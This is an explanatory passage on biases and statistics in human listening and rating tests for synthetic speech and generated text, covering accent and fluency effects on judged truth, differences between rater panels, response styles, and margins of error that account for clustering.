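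In a second experiment, 27 other listeners were told in advance that the study was about whether speech that is hard to understand seems less true. They no longer believed speakers with a mild accent less than native speakers (7.52 against 7.47), but they still believed speakers with a heavy accent less (6.90).

In *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate a 2021 follow-up by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari. In that study, British listeners believed Polish-accented speakers less, but the difference was smaller if they had first listened to Polish-accented stories. Barlow and colleagues registered their plan in advance and used the same recordings with 216 listeners. They found no effect of accent on belief, and listeners with negative stereotypes of Polish migrants didn't rate the Polish-accented statements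 differently either.

The researchers note that the earlier exposure did not improve their listeners' comprehension, so the result can't rule out the idea that people believe speech less when it is hard to understand. They also list three other studies that found foreign accents did not reduce credibility, and one by a separate team that found they did. Developers of an accented synthetic voice therefore have little reason to assume that listeners will believe it less, and no reliable estimate of such an effect to correct for. Developers can check whether the accent is hard to follow by asking listeners to write down what they heard.

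### Keeping style out of correctness ratings

A judge's overall impression of a sample can affect their answer to every question about it. When Hosking and colleagues included answers written for a different request, judges marked these as less factual as well as irrelevant, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Researchers can stop one person's impression from affecting several scores by giving each criterion to different judges, but the style of a text can still influence the person who checks its facts. In Hosking and colleagues' study, a separate group rated how assertive the answers were, and the people checking for errors still missed most of the errors in the assertive answers.

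Asking judges separate questions about each quality, such as accuracy, has helped only those who can find the errors. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, the crowd panel rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955, while the experts rated them 1,040 and 787. GPT-4, which also served as a judge, rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones overall, but 165 points below them on accuracy alone.

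Indirect evidence supports asking raters to judge correctness before style. In the research that Ye and colleagues reviewed, repeating a statement raised belief in it by 0.42 standard deviations when people had done an unrelated task on first seeing it, but by only 0.10 when they had first judged whether it was true. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that the effect is absent when people focus on accuracy. The protection seems to fade after about two days, which is longer than most rating sessions last. But these experiments concern repeated statements, and a wrong but well-written caption might still persuade a judge who reads it for accuracy first.

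Hosking and colleagues have more direct evidence that order matters. The overall scores of judges who first checked an answer for errors tracked those errors more closely than the scores of judges who didn't. Some of that is inevitable, since a person who spots a mistake will both mark it and lower the score, but it suggests a checklist directs attention to errors. THumB also puts accuracy before wording, while the Indian-language voice study collected the overall choice first, which is better for capturing a first impression.

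Telling judges to ignore style takes less effort, but it has had little success. Ye and colleagues found that warning people that some statements were false made no reliable difference, and Lev-Ari and Keysar's warning worked only for mild accents. Instructions may still be worth including because they are easy to add.

Marking errors helps only if judges look for them. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked each type of error before giving an overall score, but they still missed most of the factual errors in the assertive answers. A judge who is asked one yes-or-no question about a whole answer can rely on a general impression, which is harder to do when checking each claim separately. Trained judges are also more likely to know what to check, as professional audio describers did when they rated AI descriptions. Hosking and colleagues also suggest using trained, well-motivated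 judges and combining their marks more carefully.

The remaining remedy is to make the style the same for every system. It reverses the audio experiments, which kept the words the same and changed the sound, so there is good reason to expect it to work. For audio description, researchers can have one voice read every system's script. For captions, they can rewrite everything in one plain style. The two captions from the park would become:

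- Caption A: "A man is asleep on a park bench. A newspaper is over him. A dog is beside him. Children are playing nearby."
- Caption B: "A man is asleep on a park bench. A newspaper is on his face. A dog is chewing his shoe."

The invented children now appear in a separate sentence, and the clumsy grammar no longer counts against caption B. But rewriting can introduce or remove errors, so someone has to compare each new version with the original. The new version of caption A, for example, has lost "weary" and "loyal", two claims that nobody could confirm. The method also doesn't work for comparing the naturalness of speech systems, because judges have to rate the voice itself.

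### When fluency should count

Someone who listens to an audiobook for ten hours wants a smooth voice, and a blind viewer wants a description that is easy to follow on first hearing. When raters answer "How natural does this voice sound?" or "Which narrator would you rather listen to?", their preference for the more fluent sample is what the test is meant to measure, and removing it would make the test less useful. The preference becomes a bias when raters judge whether a description is true or covers what the listener needs to know.

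A preference for fluent output is harder to classify as bias when raters judge overall quality, because a customer may reasonably prefer a clear, well-written answer with one trivial slip to an accurate one that is painful to read. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, but they point out that better answers may simply sound more assertive. They object that pleasing output is not necessarily useful. A customer who follows a confident but wrong instruction discovers the error only after the rating has been recorded.

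Suppose a synthetic pharmacist says "take two tablets" in a warm, perfectly natural voice when the script reads "take one". The recording should get a 5 for naturalness and fail the correctness check, but a panel that hasn't seen the script will probably give it high marks for both.

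## Who the judges are: country, language, gender and age

Two panels can answer the same question about the same clips and still disagree, because people differ in how they listen and in how they use a scale. Readers of most published tests cannot allow for these differences. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, checked 80 papers from Interspeech 2022. Sixty-two did not name the platform used to recruit judges, 68 did not explain how the judges were screened, and only nine stated where the judges lived.

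### The same 200 clips and twelve panels

To see how much such details matter, Chiang and colleagues ran twelve listening tests on the same 200 clips. The clips were 50 English sentences, each in four versions: a human recording and the output of three neural text-to-speech systems, Tacotron 2, FastSpeech 2 and VITS. Nine people rated each clip from 1 to 5, so every system received 450 ratings per test, with margins of error of about 0.1.

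Eight of the tests used different panels of judges. Six panels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For five of these, workers needed at least 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. A seventh panel came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. The eighth consisted of students on a machine learning course in Taiwan, who spoke Chinese as their first language and were fluent in English.

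| Judges | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human recording | Human lead over VITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, anyone | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 0.08 |
| Mechanical Turk, good record | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 0.00 |
| Mechanical Turk, good record, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 | 0.20 |
| Mechanical Turk, good record, USA | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 | 0.08 |
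| Mechanical Turk, good record, UK | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 | 0.54 |
| Mechanical Turk, good record, India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 0.05 |
| Prolific, USA | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 | 1.00 |
| Students in Taiwan | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 | 0.30 |

Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk rated VITS almost as high as human speech, while those recruited on Prolific rated it a full point below human speech.

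The order of the systems varied less across panels than the gaps between their scores. VITS came first with all eight panels, and only FastSpeech 2 and Tacotron 2 swapped places. FastSpeech 2 never led Tacotron 2 by more than 0.09, which could be chance, while three panels put Tacotron 2 ahead by 0.21 to 0.34. A cautious interpretation is that some panels could hear that Tacotron 2 was better and others couldn't.

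The listening test in the third row shows why. Chiang and colleagues paired ten synthetic clips with human recordings and asked 90 workers with good records to pick the more natural clip in each pair. Only 29 workers picked the human recording more than seven times out of ten, and only they could take part in the next test. If all 90 had guessed every time, about 5% of them, or five workers, would have passed.

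This screening removes careless workers, but it also removes any worker who honestly preferred VITS to the human recording in all three of its pairs. The screening therefore partly caused the high score that the panel gave to human recordings, so that score can't show that ordinary listeners hear the difference. A fairer check uses clips with a fault that nobody could miss. ITU-T's standard for online listening tests, P.808, also recommends a qualifying test. In *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025), which covers a contest for programs that clean up damaged speech, the organisers checked every listening session against quality criteria and collected new ratings to replace the rejected ones.

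Chiang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between American and British workers. Americans may be more tolerant of unnatural speech, the two groups may use different headphones, and they speak different kinds of English. But the Americans on Prolific rated the synthetic voices about as harshly as the British workers on Mechanical Turk did, so nationality is a weak explanation. The workers that each site attracts may matter more. Prolific checks phone numbers and government identity documents, and Mechanical Turk may not.

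The comparison between the two sites has other problems. Nine people on Prolific each rated all 200 clips, while 90 people on Mechanical Turk rated 20 each. Judges who hear 200 clips have much more time to learn the range of quality and spread their ratings over it. A panel of nine can also be unusually strict by chance, and the reported margins of error don't account for this because they treat all 450 ratings as independent.

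The other four tests used the same platform and country (Prolific, native English speakers in the USA) but changed the instructions. Each test had a different group of judges.

| Instructions | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human recording | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five bare labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 | 32 |
| Labels that describe naturalness (the default) | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 | 43 |
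| Rate the level of distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 | 52 |
| The default, plus a list of things to consider | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 | 52 |

VITS came first, second, first and last in the four rows. The list in the fourth row named fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise. Judges who had seen only bare labels told Chiang and colleagues in interviews that they had considered nearly the same things, yet they put VITS first.

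Some of this is probably due to the judges rather than the wording. Two separate groups of Americans on Prolific received the default instructions, one in the comparison of platforms and one here. The only stated difference is that the second group had to have English as a first language. The first group rated VITS 0.10 above Tacotron 2, and the second rated it 0.09 below. If replacing nine people with nine similar people can change the winner, a change of winner between two sets of instructions is weak evidence about the instructions. The rise in VITS's score from 3.14 to 3.98 when judges rated distortion is too large to explain this way.

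### Habits in using a scale

Panels from different countries may hear the same thing and still answer differently. Some people avoid the ends of a scale and others favour them, whatever the question. Survey researchers call such habits response styles.

In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) tallied the answers that students aged about 17 gave, on a seven-point scale, to 57 questions about school and daily life.

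| | Japan | Taiwan | Canada | USA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 944 | 1,357 | 687 | 2,174 |
| Midpoint answers, out of 57 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Answers at either end, out of 57 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

The Japanese students chose the midpoint 30% of the time and the Americans 21%. The Americans used the ends of the scale a little more than the other groups did, but Canadians used them no more than the Japanese, so there is no simple divide between East and West. Within Japan, Taiwan and the USA, students who expressed more individualist views also used the ends more, though the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.24.

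Chen and colleagues then checked whether these habits had distorted the comparisons between countries. They merged the three answers on each side of the midpoint, which removes any difference in the use of extremes, and then also dropped the midpoint answers. Japanese and American students differed significantly on 47 questions originally, on 46 after the merging, and on 47 after the midpoint answers were dropped too. Between Canada and the USA, about ten of the 27 significant differences disappeared. Response styles therefore distorted comparisons more when the groups were close. The best synthetic voices are also close, so response styles are more likely to distort comparisons between them.

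Suppose a habit of moderation pulls every rating a fifth of the way toward 3. A panel that would otherwise have given two systems 4.5 and 2.0 gives them 4.2 and 2.2, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. Comparisons between panels can get the order wrong. If judges in Osaka with this habit give one voice 4.2 and judges in Chicago without it give another 4.4, the Osaka voice looks worse, although it would have scored 4.5 without the habit. The same thing can happen within a mixed panel if one system gets more of the moderate judges, so every judge should rate every system.

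Translated labels raise a harder problem, because they can change the order of systems within one panel. Suppose that judges' private impressions run from 0 to 100 and that "good" starts at 60 in two languages. "Excellent" starts at 80 in the first language, but its translation in the second is a stronger word that people use only above 90. A steady voice leaves an impression of 85 on every sentence, while an uneven voice leaves 95 on half the sentences and 65 on the rest. The steady voice therefore gets the higher average rating in the first language but the lower one in the second.

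| Labels | Steady voice | Uneven voice |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellent" starts at 80 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| "Excellent" starts at 90 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Two panels can hear the same thing and choose different winners. It is unknown how often this happens in real speech tests. The closest evidence is that German-speaking judges spread the two lowest MUSHRA ratings further apart than English-speaking judges did.

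Surveys show that people in different countries draw these boundaries differently. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) reanalysed a study of love in 45 countries. The original study had found that people report more intense love as their countries develop, up to a point, after which it declines. When Ulitzsch and colleagues let the width of each answer category vary by country, the curve became weaker and its margin of error included zero. They warn that the data cannot show which of several such adjustments is best, so researchers should try more than one.

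Researchers can also change the scale. *Response Categories and Potential Cultural Bias* (1998) compared managers from China, Japan and Hong Kong with managers from the USA, Germany and the UK, and reports that an even number of options, which leaves no midpoint, reduces the tendency to answer in the middle. However, a judge who finds a voice average then has to rate it above or below average. *Measuring feasibility*, a paper on health surveys, describes groups, including Southeast Asian and Salvadoran respondents, who would rather answer yes or no than choose among graded options. A preference test would suit these groups better, though judges who favour middle answers may also overuse its tie option.

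### Native and non-native listeners

Non-native listeners usually rank systems in roughly the same order as native listeners, but they miss some faults. For *Native and Non-native Speaker Judgements on the Quality of Synthesized Speech* (2010), Janska and Clark played ten clips to 16 native speakers of English and 16 fluent non-native speakers with various first languages. Two clips were human speech and eight came from good 2008 systems. Each judge rated every clip three times from 1 to 10, and also decided whether pairs of clips were equally natural.

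Native and non-native judges both placed the human recordings clearly first and agreed on the broad order of the rest. Non-native judges' answers to the pairs varied more, so a non-native panel has to be larger to give an equally clear result. They were also more forgiving of odd rhythm and intonation. In an order calculated from the paired answers, a smooth clip with strange prosody came seventh for native speakers and third for non-native speakers. In the ratings it came fifth and fourth, so the difference depended partly on the method. Janska and Clark conclude that what native speakers find natural will also sound natural to non-native speakers, but their data give less support for the reverse.

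*Voice Conversion Challenge 2020* found similar results in a larger test. English and Japanese panels agreed closely overall, but the English listeners gave lower scores to three systems whose speech was very hard to understand. The Japanese listeners may have blamed their own English for the words they couldn't make out.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) state in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* that the 304 people who first rated the 187 systems were also native speakers of Japanese. This supports the view that the switch to English listeners explains some of the later change in scores.

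Listeners' backgrounds matter most when the voice itself has a foreign accent. For *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) recruited 160 native speakers of English and 160 native speakers of Japanese to judge recordings of 20 Japanese learners of English and four Americans. The researchers cleaned up the recordings and made three more versions of each with programs that take speech apart and rebuild it. Each judge answered one of four questions on the five-point scale. The table gives scores only for the real voices, not the rebuilt versions.

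| "Rate how ..." | English judges, American speakers | English judges, Japanese speakers | Japanese judges, American speakers | Japanese judges, Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "natural it sounds" | 4.28 | 2.75 | 4.23 | 3.33 |
| "human-like ... it sounds" | 3.95 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| "natural it sounds as native speech" | 3.96 | 2.51 | 4.18 | 2.78 |
| "natural it sounds as non-native speech" | 3.96 | 2.91 | 3.54 | 3.10 |

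English judges gave real people with Japanese accents 2.75 for naturalness, but gave 3.69 to American speech rebuilt by the weakest of the three programs. In an ordinary test, a system that reproduced a Japanese accent perfectly could therefore score lower than a flawed one that sounded American, and a developer who trusted the scores would remove the accent.

The human-likeness question narrowed the gap between American and Japanese speakers' scores from 1.53 to 1.06 with English judges and from 0.90 to 0.35 with Japanese judges. It also separated the four versions most clearly. Judges broadly agreed on the order of the versions whatever the question, with the untouched recordings and the best program at the top. But when Japanese judges rated how natural the Japanese speakers sounded "as non-native speech", the four versions scored almost the same, between 2.97 and 3.10.

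Onda and colleagues recommend asking about human-likeness and choosing judges who know the accent, since they can better tell an accent from a fault. The advice is sensible, but the two panels came from different recruiting sites, and the results from Mechanical Turk and Prolific show that the choice of site can matter a great deal. Both panels gave the American speakers nearly the same rating for naturalness, so simple generosity doesn't explain the Japanese panel's scores.

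Native speakers may also favour their own regional accent. Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026), in *CodecMOS-Accent*, had 25 listeners rate speech in ten English accents from 24 systems. Naturalness scores averaged 3.62 when listeners shared the speaker's accent and 3.49 when they didn't. For human recordings alone, the scores were 4.15 and 4.03, but this difference was not significant. The researchers infer that people judge real speech fairly whatever its accent, and that the bias for synthetic speech appears because developers train most systems on American English.

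The figures don't support that distinction well. The gap was 0.13 for all clips and 0.12 for human recordings. It was significant only for all clips, probably because they had many more ratings. Nineteen of the 25 listeners were American, so "sharing the speaker's accent" mostly meant Americans listening to Americans. Only one listener was Scottish, which is too few to represent Scotland.

### Men and women

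In *MOS-Bias* (March 2026), Ren, Lin and colleagues compared men's and women's ratings in the data on 187 systems. The panel had 141 men, 159 women and four other people. The analysis of 39,365 ratings found the following averages.

| | Male voices | Female voices | All voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 2.93 | 3.07 | 2.99 |
| Women's ratings | 2.82 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Men rated about 0.10 higher than women for both male and female voices. Both groups rated female voices about 0.14 higher than male ones, so the gender of the voice made slightly more difference than the gender of the judge. The gap between men and women shrank as quality rose:

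| Average rating of the clip | Men's ratings minus women's |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.10 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.03 |

The ceiling effect may hide some of the difference near the top of the scale. The paper reports extremely small p-values, but all the ratings came from about 300 people, so the overall gap is much less certain than those values suggest.

Ren and colleagues did not test whether the gap changes the ranking of any systems, but it probably doesn't. Each listener heard one clip from every system, so all the systems were rated by the same mix of men and women. A constant gap would shift every score equally. A gap that shrinks smoothly from 0.17 to 0.03 as quality rises means that women spread their ratings slightly more, which doesn't change the order either.

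Gender balance matters slightly more in comparisons between separate panels. If men's and women's scores for a very poor voice differ by 0.17, the scores of a panel that is 80% men and one that is 20% men would differ by 0.6 × 0.17, or about 0.10. The lead of human recordings over VITS varied by ten times as much between Chiang and colleagues' panels. Gender balance could also change a ranking if men and women preferred different systems, but the overall gap between their scores isn't enough to tell whether they do.

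Ren and colleagues also trained a program to predict the average rating of each clip, without data on who gave the ratings. Its predictions were closer to the men's ratings (average squared error 0.37) than to the women's (0.43), although each clip had more ratings from women. The researchers conclude that average scores lean toward male standards.

A simpler explanation is that women's ratings varied more and so were harder to predict. The program's predictions correlated almost equally well with men's ratings of clips (0.81) and women's (0.80). When the researchers built a new version with a separate output trained on women's ratings, its error against those ratings fell to 0.37, but the matching output for men had an error of 0.33. The women's output was not following a male standard, yet its error was still larger.

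These results come from one Japanese panel rating English speech, nearly all of it from systems built by 2020. They can't show whether the gap exists in other countries, or for current voices, which score in the range where the gap was smallest. *ParsVoice* (2025), a collection of Persian speech, reports separate scores from 11 women and 11 men. But if individual raters' average scores have a standard deviation of half a point, which is a guess, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 0.4, so a gap of 0.10 would not be detectable.

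### Younger and older judges

The largest study of listeners' ages concerns how much people like a voice, not how natural it sounds. In *Who Finds This Voice Attractive?*, Suda, Watanabe and Takamichi (2024) had 885 Japanese-speaking listeners rate 1,800 short clips of human speech from YouTube on a scale from 1 ("dislike entirely") to 6 ("completely like"). The scale had no midpoint so that listeners couldn't choose a neutral answer.

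Listeners under 30 gave significantly higher scores than the panel as a whole. Women gave lower scores than men, as in the naturalness data, but both panels were Japanese. Men preferred female voices to male ones, while women showed no significant preference. Men's and women's scores for the same clip were strongly correlated, but they disagreed sharply on a few voices. Several men gave the top score to a clip of a young girl speaking in a relaxed way, and several women gave it the bottom score.

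Suda and colleagues also report that scores from listeners under 30 varied more from clip to clip. This may just be because there were few of them, 112 of the 885 listeners, or about three per clip in the age comparison. An average of three scores varies more by chance than an average of 20.

Older people seem to find synthetic speech more convincing than younger people do. In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025), Americans heard sentences from human speakers and from Google's Wavenet voices and decided which were which. The younger listeners were mostly around 30 and the older ones around 60. In three experiments, older listeners called the synthetic voices human more often than younger ones did, by 0.69, 1.00 and 1.02 standard deviations. They did not call the human voices human more often, so the result isn't just a habit of answering "human".

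Younger listeners were still better at telling the voices apart when Herrmann and Cui removed everything above 4 kilohertz from the clips for some of the listeners. Loss of high-frequency hearing, usually the first to go, therefore probably doesn't explain the age difference. The researchers then had 161 people identify emotions, such as anger or surprise, from the way an actor spoke neutral words. People who did this well were also better at spotting synthetic speech, and the skill explained part of the difference between age groups. Older listeners may therefore miss flat or misplaced intonation. The study excluded people with hearing aids, so more serious hearing loss could still have an effect.

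An earlier study that Herrmann and Cui describe found that older listeners also rate synthetic speech as more natural than younger listeners do. The wording of the question could exaggerate this difference. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, a review of health surveys, reports that Americans aged 65 and over tend to agree with statements more readily than younger people. They would then give a higher score to an agree-disagree item such as "This voice sounds natural" whatever they heard.

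Most speech panels have few older people. Only 13 of the 304 listeners in the 187-system test were 60 or older, and the oldest group in the test of Indian languages was aged 40 to 65. Scores from such panels may understate how human a voice will sound to older callers, and they are little help in predicting whether those callers will like or understand it. It is also unclear whether older people would rank the systems differently, since Herrmann and Cui used only one company's voices.

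### Correcting for the panel

A balanced panel, with equal numbers of men and women and a spread of ages, keeps one group from dominating the average. But if the groups disagree, the average may describe none of them. Equal numbers in each age band are also the wrong target for a product whose users are mostly over 70. Balancing several traits at once makes the groups small. Two genders, three age bands and two language backgrounds make 12 combinations, so a panel of 30 has two or three people in each.

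A second remedy is to report scores separately for each group, which would reveal a voice that pleases men but annoys women. However, each group is smaller than the whole panel, so its scores are less certain. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. Five systems form ten pairs, so testing each pair in four age groups takes 40 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these will look significant by chance if no real differences exist. Researchers should decide before the test which groups they will compare.

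Matching voices for gender, as Anand and colleagues did in India, removes the advantage that female voices had in Ren and colleagues' data, but leaves every other difference between speakers. Cooper and Yamagishi found that listeners significantly preferred professional speakers to amateurs, and that their preference for female speakers was only marginal. Scores can differ even for one person, as in the Blizzard Challenge, which used the same speaker's recordings in 2008 and 2009. Listeners preferred the 2009 recordings, which had much better sound. When possible, researchers should train all the systems on the same recordings of the same person.

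Researchers can also adjust each judge's ratings after the test. The usual method subtracts the judge's own average and divides by the judge's own standard deviation:

adjusted rating = (rating − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation

If one judge gives three systems 1, 3 and 5 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, their averages are 3 and 4 and their standard deviations are 2 and 1. Subtracting each judge's average and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets of scores into −1, 0 and 1. This removes the effects of strictness, generosity and a preference for the middle of the scale, without needing to know anyone's country or gender. Cooper and Yamagishi used this adjustment within each year's contest to compare the gap between synthetic and human speech over time. The gap narrowed year by year, apart from one unusually good system in 2010.

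The method assumes that differences in how people use the scale are only habits. If the second judge is 70 and actually hears less difference between the systems, the adjustment exaggerates the differences that judge heard. The adjustment is also unfair unless all judges hear similar sets of clips, because a judge who hears only good clips will have some of them marked below average. Since every judge's adjusted ratings average zero, they can't show whether any system is good.

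Adjusting ratings can't repair a badly translated label either. In the example of the steady and uneven voices, the second panel rated the uneven voice higher, and shifting or stretching the panel's ratings leaves it ahead. Researchers who need comparable labels could have bilingual judges rate the same clips once with each language's labels, some weeks apart. If the steady voice scores a whole point lower with one language's labels, that language's word for "excellent" needs changing.

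## How many judgments are enough, and what to report

Dividing a panel by age or gender leaves fewer judges for each score, and many panels are already small. Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015, *Are we using enough listeners?*) measured how results change as a panel shrinks. Their ratings came from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, in which 194 people judged ten synthetic voices and a human recording. For each panel size, they drew 1,000 random sub-panels that covered every sentence from every system. They counted how many of the 55 pairs of systems differed significantly and compared each sub-panel's ranking with that of all 194 judges.

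Thirty paid listeners in sound-isolated booths ranked the systems on naturalness almost exactly as the full panel did (rank correlation above 0.98). Each listener rated every synthetic voice five times, for a total of 150 ratings per voice. Wester and colleagues therefore recommend at least 30 judges and 150 ratings for every MOS. They acknowledge that the correlation is slightly inflated because each sub-panel's ratings also contributed to the full ranking.

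The number of ratings matters as well as the number of judges. The same people rated each voice's similarity to the original speaker only once, and far fewer pairs of voices differed significantly in similarity than in naturalness. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared equal numbers of ratings. The type of judge also mattered. Volunteers who took the test online found the fewest differences in naturalness, so Wester and colleagues advise anyone using a crowd to collect considerably more data. Speech experts found many differences, but their similarity ranking agreed least with the full panel's.

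Most researchers were using far fewer judges. Wester and colleagues counted 46 rating and preference tests of synthetic speech at Interspeech 2014. Twenty-eight had 20 judges or fewer, including 18 with ten or fewer. Only 15 had more than 30, and two didn't state the number. The recommended minimum comes from rating tests, so it is only a rough guide for the 24 preference tests among the 46. ITU-T's minimum for tests of audiovisual quality is similar, at 24 people in a controlled room and 35 in a public place, according to Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2018) in *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values*. Three of the four small talking-face studies described earlier had fewer than 24 judges.

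Thirty judges may still be too few for today's voices. The 2013 systems differed widely, and telling similar systems apart takes more data, which is why the Indian-language study needed 100 to 200 judges for a stable ranking. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated ratings of generated text to find the power of typical tests, meaning their chance of detecting a real difference. Even when ratings varied little, a test with 100 items had too little power to detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 unless each item had at least ten ratings. That difference is 0.2 on a five-point scale, about the size of the improvement many papers report.

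### Why 600 ratings can count as 125

A strict judge who gives one sample a 3 will probably give the next one a 3 as well, so a judge's twentieth rating adds less information than a new judge's first. The usual margin of error is calculated as if every rating were independent. Statisticians call a group of related ratings, such as those from one judge, a cluster.

The design effect measures how much the clusters cost. If each judge gives a system m ratings:

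design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective ratings = number of ratings / design effect

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between judges. It is 0 if ratings from the same judge are no more alike than ratings from different judges, and 1 if each judge gives the same rating every time.

Suppose 30 judges each give a system 20 ratings, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 600 ratings are equivalent to 600 / 4.8 = 125 independent ones. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is 0.18, compared with 0.08 for 600 independent ratings. The next table divides the same 600 ratings among different numbers of judges.

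| Judges | Ratings per judge | Design effect | Effective ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1.0 | 600 |
| 120 | 5 | 1.8 | 333 |
| 30 | 20 | 4.8 | 125 |
| 10 | 60 | 12.8 | 47 |

Asking the 30 judges for 40 ratings each would double the work but raise the effective number of ratings only from 125 to 136. However many samples each judge heard, that number could not exceed 30 / 0.2 = 150. In *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023) accordingly recommend giving each judge fewer samples, which they found makes the results more precise at no extra cost. They also found that individual judges' ratings drift over time, which is another reason for short sessions.

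*TTS-Guard* (2026), a paper on identifying stolen voice models, had 20 judges give at least 3,600 ratings to five voices in three conditions each. That is about 240 ratings for each combination, or 12 per judge. With ρ at 0.2, those 240 carry as much information as 75 independent ratings. The researchers had also excluded two people whose ratings of hidden anchors were more than 1.5 points from the panel's average. This may have removed careless judges, but it also makes the panel look more unanimous than the public would be.

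The design effect is less of a problem when the same judges rate both systems, as in MUSHRA, because differences in strictness cancel out. Judges still differ in taste, so comparisons from the same judge are correlated, though usually less than that judge's ratings are.

### Resampling whole judges

Researchers don't have to guess ρ. They can estimate the error directly from their own data with a cluster bootstrap, which imitates running the test again with other people:

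1. Group the ratings by judge.
2. Draw judges at random from the panel, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Take all of a drawn judge's ratings.
3. Stop when the new set has as many ratings as the original. If the last judge has too many, keep a random selection.
4. Calculate the mean of the new set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times.
6. Calculate the standard deviation of the 10,000 means. This is the standard error, which replaces s / √n in the margin of error.

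Imagine three judges who each rate three samples. One gives 5, 5, 5, another 4, 4, 4 and the third 3, 3, 3, for a mean of 4. Drawing nine single ratings at a time gives a standard error of 0.27, because high and low ratings nearly always mix. Drawing whole judges gives 0.47, because some draws contain the generous judge twice and the strict one not at all. The nine ratings are worth only three. (A real test needs far more than three judges for the method to be reliable.)

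### Running 113 tests again

Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, checked these methods on real listening tests. They chose 113 from a year of Google's crowd-sourced tests and reran them in October and November 2022 with the same samples and questions. Each test had about 1,000 samples with one rating apiece. Judges rated one system's naturalness from 1 to 5 in half-point steps in the MOS tests, and compared two systems on a scale from −3 to +3 in the AB tests. English made up 60% of the tests, and six other languages the rest.

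If a standard error is right, two runs of the same test should differ by about 1.13 standard errors on average. The researchers could therefore compare each method's predicted differences with those they found.

| | MOS tests | AB tests |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average difference between the two runs | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Predicted by the usual formula | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Predicted by the cluster bootstrap | 0.069 | 0.045 |
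| Predicted by the design effect | 0.068 | 0.046 |

The usual error estimates were too small by a factor of 2.83 for MOS and 1.67 for AB. A typical MOS test that reported a margin of ±0.04 should have reported about ±0.12. As a result, if two panels rated the same voice in separate MOS tests, a significance test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so about 49% of the time. For AB tests the rate would be about 24%.

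To confirm that the judges caused this, Camp and colleagues shuffled the ratings among clusters of the same sizes and ran the bootstrap again. The errors fell to roughly their usual size, so the extra error came from similarity within each judge's ratings. Cluster methods were also somewhat better at predicting which tests would change most on the second run for MOS tests, but not for AB tests.

The rerun also showed that direct AB tests gave more repeatable comparisons than subtracting one system's MOS from another's when the scores came from separate tests. The correlation between the two runs was 0.975 for AB tests and 0.835 for MOS differences. Most of these pairs were close in quality. When the researchers paired systems at random, which produces bigger gaps, the correlation for MOS differences rose to 0.945. Rank correlation was also higher for AB tests, at 0.81 compared with 0.60,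 but the margins of error overlap.

Camp and colleagues tested one system in each MOS test and collected one rating per sample. In many academic tests, every judge rates all the systems, which removes much of the effect of differences in judges' strictness, so the 2.83 probably doesn't apply to comparisons between systems in those tests. The researchers also expect complications when several people rate the same sample, because those ratings resemble one another too. For such tests they suggest mixed-effects models, which estimate separate effects for each judge and each sample. Since all the data came from one company's crowd workers, a laboratory with a careful panel may find smaller errors.

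### Means or ranks

All these calculations average the ratings, which assumes that the labels are evenly spaced. Clark, Podsiadło and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical analysis of the Blizzard Challenge 2007 listening test results*, avoid this assumption by comparing medians and using a rank test to decide which systems differ.

Seven of the 17 systems had the same median, 3, though their means ranged from 2.7 to 3.4. The researchers accepted this loss of detail because they thought readers draw unfounded conclusions from small differences in means. But the rank test found a significant difference between two of the seven, systems E and N, which would look equal in a table of medians.

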